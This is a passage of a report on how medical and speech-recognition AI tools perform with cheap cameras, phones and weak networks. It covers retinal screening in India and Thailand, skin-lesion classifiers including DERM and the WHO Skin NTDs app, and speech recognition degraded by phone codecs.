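The most detailed account of the tool in daily use comes from the Aravind eye hospitals in southern India, which had screened about 600,000 people with it. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The tool's sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

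These figures cover gradable photographs only. The tool rejected 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists who set the reference standard called 596 (13.1%) ungradable. If the sample is typical, the tool would make about 46,000 more rejections than the ophthalmologists across 600,000 people. It flagged at most 906 images for disease, 674 for moderate retinopathy or worse and up to 232 more for macular oedema, so it rejected more images than it flagged.

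Staff at these clinics already try to avoid refusals by taking up to three photographs of each eye. If all of them fail, they widen the pupil with drops and try again. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality cut-off to keep the grading accurate, and that each institution could in principle have its own cut-off.

Brant and colleagues also estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. That is a substantial benefit if those people reached the hospital, but the estimate doesn't show how many did.

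### When the photograph never arrives

The tool in the Thai field study ran on a remote server, so clinics had to upload each photograph over their internet connection. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and some connections failed altogether, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph per eye, uploading would take two to three minutes per patient, which would limit a clinic to 20 to 30 patients an hour even without other delays.

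One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients." That is 12 minutes per patient, so normal upload time accounts for at most a quarter of the delay. Outages and repeated photographs probably caused much of the rest.

A lost connection does not count towards the rejection rate, because the tool never receives an image to reject. If the nurse keeps trying until the upload works, the results record an ordinary case and omit the hours of waiting. If the patient goes home before then, a study that counts only uploaded images leaves that patient out.

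Yuan and Lee's (2022) commentary on the prospective study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, listed slow internet among the problems without a validated solution. *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Thai project that ran a cloud-based system at a community hospital for 32 weeks, alternating weekly between AI and human graders, and recorded no failures or interruptions. This was one hospital, and a rural clinic may have a much weaker connection.

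Another option is to run the model on the device. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma and AMD* describes a handheld, phone-based retinal camera that detects three eye diseases without a connection. Researchers in Pune, India, found it highly accurate in a prospective study. An offline tool doesn't need to upload images, but it still has to deal with dark and blurred photographs.

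### What refusals do to sensitivity

Suppose 100 people with sight-threatening retinopathy come to a clinic. The tool rejects the photographs of 20 of them and has a sensitivity of 95% on the photographs it accepts, so it flags 76 of the remaining 80 people. The clinic refers the 20 people with rejected photographs to a specialist. Half of them go, and the specialist recognises the disease in all 10. The programme has found 86 of the 100 people, although the tool's published sensitivity is 95%.

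If *s* is the sensitivity on accepted images, *r* the rejection rate among people with the disease, and *a* the share of refused patients who attend follow-up, the programme finds (1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *a* of the true cases. A developer can raise *s* by making the quality filter stricter. A version that refuses 30% of photographs and has a sensitivity of 97% on the rest would look better in a paper, but if half the refused patients attended follow-up, it would find only 83 of every 100 true cases.

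Follow-up attendance varies widely. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports on a Tanzanian trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with referable retinopathy, 18.2% saw a specialist within eight weeks after standard screening, compared with 35.9% after AI-supported screening. At the Thai community hospital, Chotcomwongse and colleagues found that 89.1% of patients with confirmed disease attended. All three figures are for people with a positive result. Attendance is probably lower among people who hear only that their photograph failed, because they have less reason to travel.

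The example also assumes that disease has no effect on whether the tool accepts a photograph, which is unlikely. Cataracts cloud the view of the retina, and advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding into the gel that fills the eye. In the Indian sample, the tool rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease of some kind.

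Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the tool still rejects 200 photographs, but 40 of them, rather than 20, come from people with the disease. The table shows how many of the 100 the programme finds in each case.

| Share of refused patients who attend | Found if the tool refuses 20 of the 100 | Found if the tool refuses 40 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 57 |
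| 18% | 80 | 64 |
| 36% | 83 | 71 |
| 50% | 86 | 77 |
| 89% | 94 | 93 |
| 100% | 96 | 97 |

If everyone attends, refusals slightly improve detection compared with the tool alone, because the specialist catches cases that the tool would have missed. If few attend, detection depends heavily on how many sick people the tool refuses. The published sensitivity is 95% in every row.

These counts treat every flagged patient as found, but flagged patients also have to travel to a specialist. If only half of each group goes, 38 of the 76 flagged patients and 10 of the 20 refused patients reach one, a total of 48. A tool that accepted every photograph and kept its 95% sensitivity would get 47 or 48 people to the specialist at the same attendance rate. Refusing images therefore makes almost no difference to the total, provided that refused patients attend as often as flagged ones. They may attend less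 often, because a clinic can telephone a patient with a positive result and explain why the visit matters.

### Whether refusing is the safe choice

Developers can defend a strict filter by arguing that the tool should refuse any photograph it cannot read well. Models read poor photographs less reliably than good ones, and a wrong "no disease" result does more harm than no result. In this argument, a patient with the wrong result goes home reassured, while a patient with no result gets a proper examination elsewhere.

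Specialists in the 2018 study agreed with most of the disputed refusals, which supports the claim about reliability. However, a poor photograph can still be useful, because an image too dim for a confident grade can show a large bleed. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* evaluates an algorithm on 19,408 images, including 4,057 ungradable ones. The algorithm did better than the human graders even on the ungradable images.

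The claim about harm is stronger. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years. Someone at that stage who is wrongly told they are clear may lose their sight before the next screening.

The argument's weakest assumption is that refused patients get an examination, which depends on the health service and the patient's circumstances. Yuan and Lee warn that specialist care might not be available even if AI leads to more referrals. If the tool could still catch 60% of cases in the photographs it refuses, it would find 12 of the 20 people in the example above, two more than the specialist sees when half attend. Refusing poor images finds more people only when the attendance rate is higher than the tool's sensitivity on those images. The missed patients would also be in different positions, because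 the tool would wrongly reassure the eight it missed, while the ten refused patients who stayed at home would at least know that they had no result.

Refusal also shifts costs and delay to the patient. In the clinic with 1,000 people, if disease has no effect on photograph quality, the tool refuses photographs from 180 people who do not have sight-threatening retinopathy. If half of them travel, 90 people lose a day to learn that they do not have it. The developer pays none of these costs, and the published accuracy may rise. Some of these patients were better served before the tool arrived, when a specialist read their photographs remotely and they travelled only if the photographs showed a problem.

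Such a trip can still be useful, because the specialist may find a cataract or another eye disease. The rule that Google's researchers introduced in Thailand is a reasonable compromise. Specialists read the refused photographs remotely, and patients travel only if a specialist also judges it necessary. In the example, specialists would read 200 photographs instead of 1,000. This takes up specialists' time, which is scarce in Thailand, and works only if someone has budgeted for it.

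### How a paper should report rejected inputs

Under the STARD-AI checklist, researchers should state how they handled unclear results. For a tool that clinics will use with cheap cameras and slow connections, a paper should report how many people came for screening, how many were photographed, how many photographs reached the server, how many the tool accepted after retakes, and how many referred patients attended. It should break down rejection rates by camera, site and age, since a single average can hide a clinic where the tool rejects every third patient. The 2018 Thai study did part of this well by listing the tool's rejections separately from the graders'.

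Researchers should report accuracy at least twice, once for accepted photographs and once for everyone. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the tool refuses photographs from 20% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it. On the rest, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If researchers count a refusal as a referral, sensitivity is 96% and specificity 76%. If they count it as an all-clear, sensitivity is 76% and specificity 96%. The more realistic pair depends on what the clinic does with patients whose photographs are refused and whether those patients attend follow-up.

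*Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* included ungradable images in its accuracy calculation because cataracts often make images unreadable in poorer countries, and those patients need a referral. It also scored each patient rather than each eye, since the patient is the one who has to travel.

Researchers should also examine at least a random sample of the patients with rejected images in person, with dilated pupils. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the tool rejects images from sick people more often than from healthy ones, and the table above shows how much this matters. For tools that need a connection, a paper should give the typical and worst upload times, the hours lost to outages, and the number of people who left without a result.

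## Skin images, phone cameras and approved hardware

Retinal screening requires a special camera, but anyone with a phone can photograph a mole. Tools that assess skin therefore receive a wider variety of images than retinal tools do. The images differ mainly in who takes them and whether that person uses a dermoscope.

A dermoscope is a lighted magnifying lens that a clinician usually presses against the skin. It cuts surface glare, so its images show fine pigment patterns and small blood vessels that the naked eye cannot make out. A clinician's close-up is an ordinary photograph taken from a short distance. It gives a model the colour, outline and surroundings of a lesion, but little of the structure under the surface. A patient's phone photo can contain the same information as a close-up, but the light, distance, angle and focus vary far more, and the picture may include clothes or furniture.

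Some dermoscopes clip onto phones, so a phone can take all three kinds of image, and published figures often mix them. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) counts any phone photograph as a smartphone image, with or without a clip-on lens. Across the pooled studies, the AUROC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 in smartphone settings. It was 0.89 for people with lighter skin and 0.82 for people with darker skin. The figures for the three settings come from different studies with different patients, so they do not show how much of the decline between settings comes from the images.

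### The same lesions with and without a dermoscope

A better way to measure the effect of the lens is to photograph the same lesions with and without it. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, using 350 lesions from the skin clinic at Heidelberg University. They tested Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial network trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, on a dermoscopic image and a close-up of each lesion. Of the lesions, 195 were malignant or premalignant, and biopsies confirmed about nine in ten of all 350 diagnoses.

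| Result | Dermoscopic images | Close-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 350 lesions | 279 | 241 |
| Sensitivity | 88.2% | 60.5% |
| Specificity | 69.0% | 79.4% |
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| Melanomas missed, of 106 | 8 | 38 |
| Basal cell carcinomas missed, of 35 | 1 | 13 |

The network gave most kinds of lesion lower scores on close-ups, so it flagged 150 lesions instead of 220, with no error message. It missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms, so the drop of 38 in correct answers understates the harm.

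Vollmer and colleagues then lowered the threshold for close-ups from 0.5 to 0.31. Sensitivity rose to 69.7%, recovering about a third of the lost sensitivity, while specificity fell to 74.8%. They chose the threshold using the same close-ups they then scored, so it would probably do slightly worse on new patients. The experiment cannot show whether the rest of the loss arose because the close-ups lack the necessary detail or because the network, trained only on dermoscopic images, never learned to recognise useful signs in them.

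Most of the close-ups came from single-lens reflex cameras, and 39 came from phones. Sensitivity was 65.2% on the phone photographs and 59.9% on the others, while specificity was 100% on the phone photographs and 78.4% on the others. With so few phone photographs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 45% to 81%. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the perfect specificity may mean the network gives lower scores to lower-quality images, but then sensitivity should have dropped too, and it did not. The results better support the view that the lack of a dermoscope reduced performance, and that phones used by hospital staff did no worse than expensive cameras.

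More than half of the lesions were malignant or premalignant, a far higher share than a family doctor would see, so the sensitivity and specificity might be different in a village clinic. The comparison between the two kinds of image is still sound, because both show the same lesions.

### From dermoscopic images to phone photographs

Most studies compare separate collections of images, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) used 11,259 images, mostly dermoscopic, from two public collections to train a model, setting some aside for testing. They also tested it on 1,376 phone photographs from Brazil. The model classified each image as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a mole or benign keratosis (a harmless growth).

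The main measure was macro-F1. For each diagnosis, the F1 score combines precision (for melanoma, the share of the model's melanoma calls that are right) with sensitivity (the share of melanomas it finds). If precision is *P* and sensitivity is *S*, F1 is 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*), which is closer to the lower of the two. On the phone photographs, 21% of the model's melanoma calls were right and it found 41% of the melanomas, which gives an F1 of about 28%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the diagnoses, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Ordinary accuracy gives common diagnoses more weight, so a model that called every image a mole would be right about 70% of the time on the original collections.

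Macro-F1 fell from 74.3% on the original collections to 54.9% on the phone photographs. The table shows each diagnosis's average F1 over five training runs and its share of the images.

| Diagnosis | F1, original collections | F1, phone photographs | Share of original images | Share of phone images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 76.5% | 77.3% | 5.3% | 61.4% |
| Melanoma | 58.2% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
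| Mole | 89.7% | 60.8% | 69.8% | 17.7% |
| Benign keratosis | 72.8% | 54.3% | 10.6% | 17.1% |

The AUROC, averaged over the four diagnoses, fell only from 0.926 to 0.880. For melanoma it stayed at 0.86, but the share of melanomas the model caught dropped from 67% to 41%. The model still ranked the lesions about as well, but its decisions no longer matched its scores, and it labelled 43% of the melanomas as moles.

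The last two columns of the table show that the camera is not the only cause of the performance gap. Melanoma was almost four times rarer in the phone photographs, which lowers precision even if the model performs just as well on each lesion. To remove this effect, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew equal numbers of images for each diagnosis from both sources. The gap in macro-F1 shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so the mix of diagnoses explains about a quarter of the original gap.

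The remaining 14.8 points reflect several differences. The phone photographs came from another country and other patients, and most of the training images were taken with a dermoscope. The collections also defined benign keratosis differently, and biopsies had confirmed only 58% of the Brazilian diagnoses, though these included every cancer.

Shakir and colleagues also gave the model a rule for passing uncertain cases to a specialist. The model kept 32% of cases from the original collections and was right on 98% of them, while on phone photographs it kept 11.5% and was right on 93%. The rule limited the errors, but a clinic using phone photographs would need a specialist for almost nine in ten patients.

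Moving between two sets of phone photographs can hurt accuracy too. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that staff at a Brazilian university hospital used to photograph skin lesions during consultations. The researchers trained several networks on the same public collection of Brazilian phone photographs that Shakir and colleagues used for testing. The networks averaged 74.6% accuracy on that collection and 49.8% on the hospital's photographs. When the researchers trained them on the hospital's photographs instead, accuracy was 80.4% on those photographs and still 71.8% on the public collection.

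Bezerra and colleagues also tried removing poor photographs from the public collection before training. This raised accuracy on the hospital's photographs by only two points, to 52.0%, so blur and bad lighting in the training images were a small part of the problem. Local photographs helped much more, but the 80.4% accuracy may be too high. The hospital's 3,401 images show only 200 different lesions, and the paper does not explain whether images of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test sets.

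### Patients' own photographs in California

The strongest evidence that ordinary photographs can be good enough comes from *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), a Google-funded study by researchers at Google and Stanford. The study tested a model that ranks 419 possible skin conditions using up to six photographs and 25 facts about the patient, such as symptoms and medical history. The model was trained on 41,290 cases, mainly with photographs taken by clinicians, and the test cases came from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area.

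The correct diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions in 73.6% of cases for the 1,681 patients whose clinicians took the photographs, and in 70.7% for the 569 patients who took their own. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.214).

The model did worse at Stanford than in development, where its top-3 accuracy was 82.6%, probably because the mix of skin conditions was different. A larger share of the Stanford cases were skin infections, such as shingles and ringworm, and a smaller share were moles, acne, eczema or psoriasis. When the researchers resampled the Stanford cases to match the development mix, accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs and 79.1% on patients' photographs.

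Much of the loss was recoverable. Adjusting the model's scores to match the mix of conditions at Stanford, without retraining, added about 4 points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients'. Combining that adjustment with retraining on Stanford examples of the conditions that were rare in development brought the total gain to about 13 points on both kinds of photograph. Retraining only the model's last layer worked equally well, which matters to a hospital with little computing power.

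The Stanford results are limited evidence about cheap cameras. The clinicians also used phones, so the study compares two groups of photographers rather than two types of equipment. The researchers knew which phone had taken the picture in only about a tenth of the cases, and found no appreciable difference between models among those. The reference standard was a panel of dermatologists who looked at the same photographs as the model, so detail missing from a photograph would not have lowered the model's score.

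Patients' photographs may also have reduced the model's accuracy in a way that the averages don't show. Stanford's dermatologists agreed with the panel more often on cases with patients' photographs (87.3%) than on the others (78.7%), which suggests that the patients' cases were easier. The model did not do better on them, and in cases where the whole panel agreed, its accuracy was 82% with clinicians' photographs and 72% with patients', while the Stanford dermatologists scored above 90% on both.

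Even so, the study is good evidence that a model trained on a large and varied set of ordinary photographs can handle patients' snapshots. It does not contradict the Heidelberg result. Moleanalyzer pro was trained only on dermoscopic images and had to detect cancer, whereas most of the Google model's test cases were rashes, infections and other conditions that doctors often recognise without a dermoscope.

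### Telling image quality from case mix

Testers can separate the effect of a different mix of cases from the effect of worse photographs by measuring accuracy for each condition. Suppose a model is right on 90% of eczema cases and 50% of fungal infections. In development, 80% of the cases were eczema and the rest were fungal infections, so overall accuracy was 82%. In a new clinic where only 40% are eczema, accuracy would fall to 66% even if the photographs were just as good.

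Suppose the clinic measures an accuracy of 58%, with 85% on eczema and 40% on fungal infections. Weighting these two figures by the development mix gives 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for 18 of the 24 points lost. The other 6 may come from the photographs, although more severe disease or different skin tones could also cause them.

This calculation needs enough cases of each condition, which are hardest to get for rare ones. Testers can avoid the problem by photographing the same lesions with both devices, as in Heidelberg, and a clinic could do this by borrowing a dermoscope for a few weeks. Testers can also ask a specialist to read the poor photographs. If the specialist reads them well, the model can probably improve, but if the specialist fails as often as the model, the photographs have probably lost information that retraining can't restore.

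The cause determines what to spend money on. The clinic can keep its phones if the problem is case mix, because the developer can adjust the scores or add examples of the unfamiliar conditions. If the problem is the images, the clinic may need a dermoscope, better lighting or a model trained on photographs like its own.

### The WHO Skin NTDs app in Kenya

Parts of sub-Saharan Africa have one dermatologist for every 500,000 to 1 million people, and nurses and clinical officers are often the only people who examine a patient's skin. The World Health Organization (WHO) helped develop an app for them called Skin NTDs, named after neglected tropical diseases (NTDs) such as leprosy and leishmaniasis, which mainly affect poor people. The health worker photographs the skin with a phone, and the app lists possible diagnoses, each with low, medium or high confidence. It covers 12 NTDs and 24 common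 skin conditions.

*Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives of the World Health Organization Skin Neglected Tropical* (Quilter, Nyangacha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app's training data included 5,760 images of neglected tropical diseases, 16,577 of other skin conditions, 2,469 of healthy skin and 50,000 that did not show skin. About 70% of the images showed dark skin, so the data resembled the app's intended patients far more closely than most dermatology collections do.

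Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care*, report the test of the app's accuracy. Over five months, 40 health workers in five Kenyan counties uploaded 605 photographs of patients' skin, and three dermatologists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. Accuracy was 80% for the diseases with more training photographs. Few tools in this field have been tested, as this one was, in the field with the staff who would use them and the phones they would run on. But the abstract gives no accuracy for the other diseases, and no sensitivity or specificity for any. The diseases with few training photographs may well be the ones health workers rarely see and need the most help with.

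Quilter and colleagues interviewed 36 of the 47 health workers who had tried the app. Many said it had made them more confident. Before, they had often referred patients with skin problems to specialist clinics that ran once a week or once a month, or sent a photograph to a dermatologist over WhatsApp and did not always get a reply. With the app, they treated more patients themselves, which saved those patients a trip to a clinic. The 11 who did not return for the interviews may have been less enthusiastic.

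The diagnostic part of the app works only online. Some workers had no trouble with this, and one nurse found a spot at her facility with a better signal. Others, in rural facilities, could not use the diagnostic part when the network failed. The study gave each worker 5,000 Kenyan shillings (about $38) for mobile data over roughly six months, so the results do not show how many workers would use the app if they had to buy the data themselves.

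Several workers also got the message "not human skin" when photographing patients. One clinician tried brighter light and different positions, but neither helped. A public health officer worried that, when the app failed, the patient would think the health worker did not know what he was doing. Some believed the app could not recognise dark skin. Nobody tested this, and the training images make it less likely, but it deserves a proper check because, if the app rejects darker skin more often, the people it is meant for will get the fewest results.

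Most of the workers compared the app's suggestions with their own judgement and consulted a colleague if the two disagreed. A minority relied on it heavily, and one public health officer treated the output as "100% this is the skin condition". Such reliance matters more as referrals fall. When staff referred almost everyone, a specialist could correct a wrong diagnosis, but a patient treated locally for the wrong disease may not see anyone else for months. Quilter and colleagues therefore suggest that the app should lean towards false alarms rather than missed cases.

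### DERM's approved cameras and lenses

A developer can also restrict the equipment. DERM, a skin-cancer tool from Skin Analytics, has been in use in Britain since 2020. It can decide whether a patient needs a referral without a clinician reviewing the result, although NICE, which assesses health technologies for England, and NHS England set their own conditions. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) limits users to submitting images from approved hardware.

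Skin Analytics' *Approved Hardware List* (August 2026) lists the hardware combinations permitted outside the United States. For dermoscopic images, it allows only certain iPhones with one of two DermLite lenses. These phones range from the iPhone 11 to the iPhone 17 Pro Max but exclude some models in between, including every iPhone 12. For photographs without a lens, it also allows some Samsung Galaxy phones, including models from the cheaper A series.

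The company's own trials show why it is strict. In one, DERM on an iPhone 11 caught 97.5% of cancers with the DL200HR lens and 93.4% with the DL1 lens, at almost the same specificity. The DL1 would miss more than twice as many cancers. In another trial, the AUROC for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, was 88.9% with an iPhone 6S, 88.5% with the newer iPhone 11 and 84.9% with a Samsung 10. Newer or more expensive phones were not reliably more accurate, much as with the voice recorders worn by children.

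An approved list protects patients only if clinics follow it. Skin Analytics' *What do we mean by hardware?* warns that performance on other devices would be "unpredictable", and makes the user liable for it. The company's January 2025 list included the iPhone 6s and a Samsung phone for dermoscopic images, but neither is on the August 2026 list. A clinic with a small budget may have to replace a working phone to keep following the list.

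Before analysing an image, DERM also checks that it shows skin and is of the expected type, dermoscopic or ordinary, and rejects it if it is too dark or blurred. If a dermoscopic image fails, DERM stops, even if the user has also sent good ordinary photographs, which prevents a clinic from switching to the less specific mode without noticing. The checks do not identify the make of phone, though, so a sharp, bright picture from an unapproved phone with unusual colour processing could pass.

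Of 117,824 lesions that clinics sent to DERM in 2025, 1.0% got no result because staff could not take a dermoscopic image, 0.7% because the images failed the checks and 0.2% because of network problems. These patients went to a clinician instead. These figures come from health services with approved equipment and a clinician to fall back on, so they are a poor guide to rejection rates elsewhere. Google's retinal tool rejected about a fifth of the photographs in its Indian sample.

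Filtering ordinary phone photographs is harder. Engel (2026), in *Beyond Blur*, built a filter for the photographs that patients send to dermatologists and set it to accept at least 90% of usable cases. The filter let through 16% of the unusable cases when three dermatologists had agreed on whether the photographs were usable, and half when they had disagreed. Engel accepts this because refusing a usable photograph can deny someone care, while passing a bad one mostly wastes a doctor's time. That reasoning depends on a doctor looking at the photograph next. If an AI tool does instead, a bad photograph can lead to an error that nobody notices, so a stricter filter makes more sense.

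### What the lens-free mode means for poorer sites

DERM version 5 can also work without a dermoscope, using at least two ordinary photographs of the lesion. Skin Analytics tells clinics to use this mode only when patients have no access to dermoscopic images or the lesion is too large for the lens. The organisation that buys the tool decides when these conditions apply. The table gives the company's figures at its default thresholds.

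| Result | Both kinds of image | Dermoscopic only | Lens-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught | 96.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| All skin cancers caught | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Benign lesions cleared | 78.1% | 77.5% | 51.1% |

Moleanalyzer pro used the same threshold for close-up photos as for dermoscopic images, and it missed many more cancers on the close-ups. Skin Analytics sets separate thresholds for its tool, DERM, with and without a dermoscopic lens. Without the lens, DERM catches as many cancers but clears far fewer harmless lesions. Separate thresholds are the safer choice for a tool that may discharge patients without a doctor's review.

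Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancers. With a dermoscope, DERM flags 49 of the cancers and 214 benign lesions, a total of 263. Without one, it flags the same 49 cancers and 465 benign lesions, a total of 514. The lens-free mode still avoids almost half of the referrals that would be made if everyone were referred, but it nearly doubles the specialists' work compared with the dermoscopic mode.

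In a city with plenty of dermatologists, the extra referrals mostly mean more appointments and worry. Clinics without a dermoscope are more likely to be in places with few dermatologists, where the extra referrals can lead to deaths. If the nearest hospital can see only 300 of the 514 referred patients and chooses them at random, it will see about 29 of the 49 people with cancer. With a dermoscope, only 263 patients would be referred, and the hospital could see them all. The hospital could reduce the harm by seeing suspected melanomas first, since DERM's results include the suspected disease, but prioritizing is hard when nine out of ten patients do not have cancer.

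The figures may not hold at such a clinic either. Skin Analytics calls the test data large, diverse and consecutive but has not published them, and it has run DERM mainly in Britain, where clinics have approved equipment. The company has tested DERM mostly on people with light to medium skin and advises caution with the two darkest of the six standard skin types. DERM also excludes lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, where melanoma often appears in people with dark skin. A health service in East Africa would need a local validation before relying on either mode.

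A funder can also compare the costs of the two modes. In the example, a dermoscope saves about 250 specialist visits for every 1,000 lesions, and one lens can serve a clinic for years. But under the current list, a clinic that owns Samsung phones would have to buy an iPhone as well as the lens.

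## Speech recognition on cheap phones and narrow networks

In speech recognition, the speaker usually supplies the microphone. A clinic can buy its camera from an approved list, but a voice service for farmers has to work with whatever phones they own. Unlike retinal tools, which can reject a poor image, most speech recognition systems return text for almost any recording, and a wrong word looks the same on the screen as a right one.

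### From the mouth to the transcript

Before a voice reaches the phone, walls add echo, and wind and engines add noise. Both get louder relative to the voice as the speaker moves away from the microphone. Other people's voices are a particular problem because the system can transcribe them too. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a recogniser on 265 real recordings in which a second person talked near the caller. The word error rate was 23.19%, and almost all the errors were the second person's words. Noise suppression does not solve this, because it removes hums and rustles but keeps speech. VoxLock, a program that isolates the caller's voice, cut the error rate to about 5%, but such programs can also delete words from a caller who is alone.

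Phone microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the pattern differs from phone to phone. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) uses measurements of 20 smartphone models from ten manufacturers. Each phone had recorded a sweep of tones in a room without echoes to measure its impulse response, which describes how the phone changes any sound. Researchers can apply that response to a clean recording to approximate what the phone would have captured. The study looked at voice disorders rather than transcription, but the method works for any speech. It does not reproduce the effects of software that adjusts the volume or removes noise while a person talks, because that software treats each moment differently.

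A phone records sound by measuring it thousands of times a second, and the recording can hold frequencies only up to half that rate. Most speech recognition models take audio at 16,000 samples a second, which keeps frequencies up to 8 kHz. An ordinary phone call uses 8,000 samples a second and keeps frequencies up to about 3.4 kHz. That is enough for vowels, but much of the sound of an "s" or an "f" is higher, so "sail" and "fail" are easy to confuse on a call.

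A codec then compresses the audio so that it uses less network capacity. It discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, but a model may have relied on those details in training. The network can also lose packets of data. On a live call, a lost packet leaves a gap because there is no time to resend it. A slow connection usually delays a voice message without damaging it, because there is time to resend what was lost. If the audio arrives at 8 kHz, software converts it to 16 kHz, but this only adds samples between the existing ones and can't restore the frequencies that the call removed.

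Finally, the model chooses the words that best fit both the audio and the language patterns it learned in training. When the audio is unclear, the patterns count for more, so the model tends to replace unclear words with common ones. The result is clean text that, unlike a blurred photograph, doesn't show the reader that the input was poor.

### What read-speech benchmarks leave out

Published accuracy figures often come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven models with word error rates of 1.4% to 2.4% on LibriSpeech. The same models had rates of 20% to 64% on AfriSpeech-200, in which speakers from 13 African countries read English aloud. Whisper-large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had a rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech and 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200.

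Accent, recording conditions and vocabulary (part of the African collection is clinical text) could all contribute to the difference. Hesitations and interruptions cannot explain it, because both collections consist of read speech. Sahara V2, which the company Intron Health trained on African English, had an error rate of 11.8% on the same recordings. Different training could therefore have prevented more than half of Whisper's errors, and the microphones had captured enough information to get those words right. However, Intron's own staff ran the comparison, and it includes no LibriSpeech figure for their model.

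### Simulated phone networks in Hindi

Basu, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, simulated several steps of the path separately. They copied Hindi recordings from two public test sets, at 16 kHz and 16 bits per sample, and degraded the copies in controlled ways. They ran two models on the copies, one built for Indian languages and one a version of Whisper adapted to Hindi. The paper charts the error rates but does not tabulate them, so the table gives the researchers' description of each result.

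| Simulated network | What the researchers did to the audio | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2G (GSM) | Reduced it to 8 kHz and passed it through the GSM codec | Consistently worse |
| 3G | Removed frequencies above 3.4 kHz and reduced it to 8 kHz, with no codec | Close to the original |
| 4G | Removed frequencies above 8 kHz | Close to the original |
| 5G | Passed it through Opus, a modern codec | Slightly worse |

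GSM compression probably caused most of the harm in Basu and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that narrow bandwidth does the most harm. Their 3G result suggests this because the simulated 2G and 3G audio lost roughly the same frequencies, but only the 2G audio went through a codec.

The 4G result is less informative than it looks because the simulation removed almost nothing from the 16 kHz recordings, which contain no frequencies above 8 kHz. Real 3G and 4G calls also use codecs and lose packets. The simulations included neither, so the results for both networks are best read as an upper limit on how well the models would do on real calls. A service with 2G callers could accept recorded messages instead of live calls, since an app can send a better-quality file over a slow connection.

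The researchers also reduced the precision of each sample. A 16-bit sample can take 65,536 values, a 10-bit sample 1,024 and an 8-bit sample 256. Recognition was stable at 12 and 10 bits, got sharply worse at 8 and was much worse at 6. The 8-bit result does not necessarily apply to every 8-bit system. Traditional telephone networks also use 8 bits, but they space the values more finely for quiet sounds, while the experiment spaced them evenly.

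Basu and colleagues cut recordings to 4 kHz or 8 kHz and restored them to 16 kHz in several ways. Ordinary resampling caused a moderate loss of accuracy. VoiceFixer and AudioSR, neural networks that generate the missing high frequencies, produced audio that sounds better to people but led to more transcription errors. The researchers suggest that the networks add sounds that seem natural to people but mislead the recogniser, though they did not test this. A deployer who listens to the restored audio would probably approve it, so the only useful check is to compare transcripts.

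### One conversation on three devices

Simulations change one thing at a time but leave out much of what a real device does. *MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same conversations on three real devices at once. Eleven people, in pairs, discussed scientific papers, with one person speaking English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. The recordings last about 65 minutes in total. The table shows Whisper's word error rate for each device on audio cut by hand into single-language segments and on audio cut by two automatic methods.

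| Device | Cut by hand | Automatic (PyanNet) | Automatic (SHAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 12.12% | 23.19% | 27.46% |
| Conference unit | 12.98% | 22.78% | 31.16% |
| USB microphone array | 18.65% | 21.89% | 28.16% |

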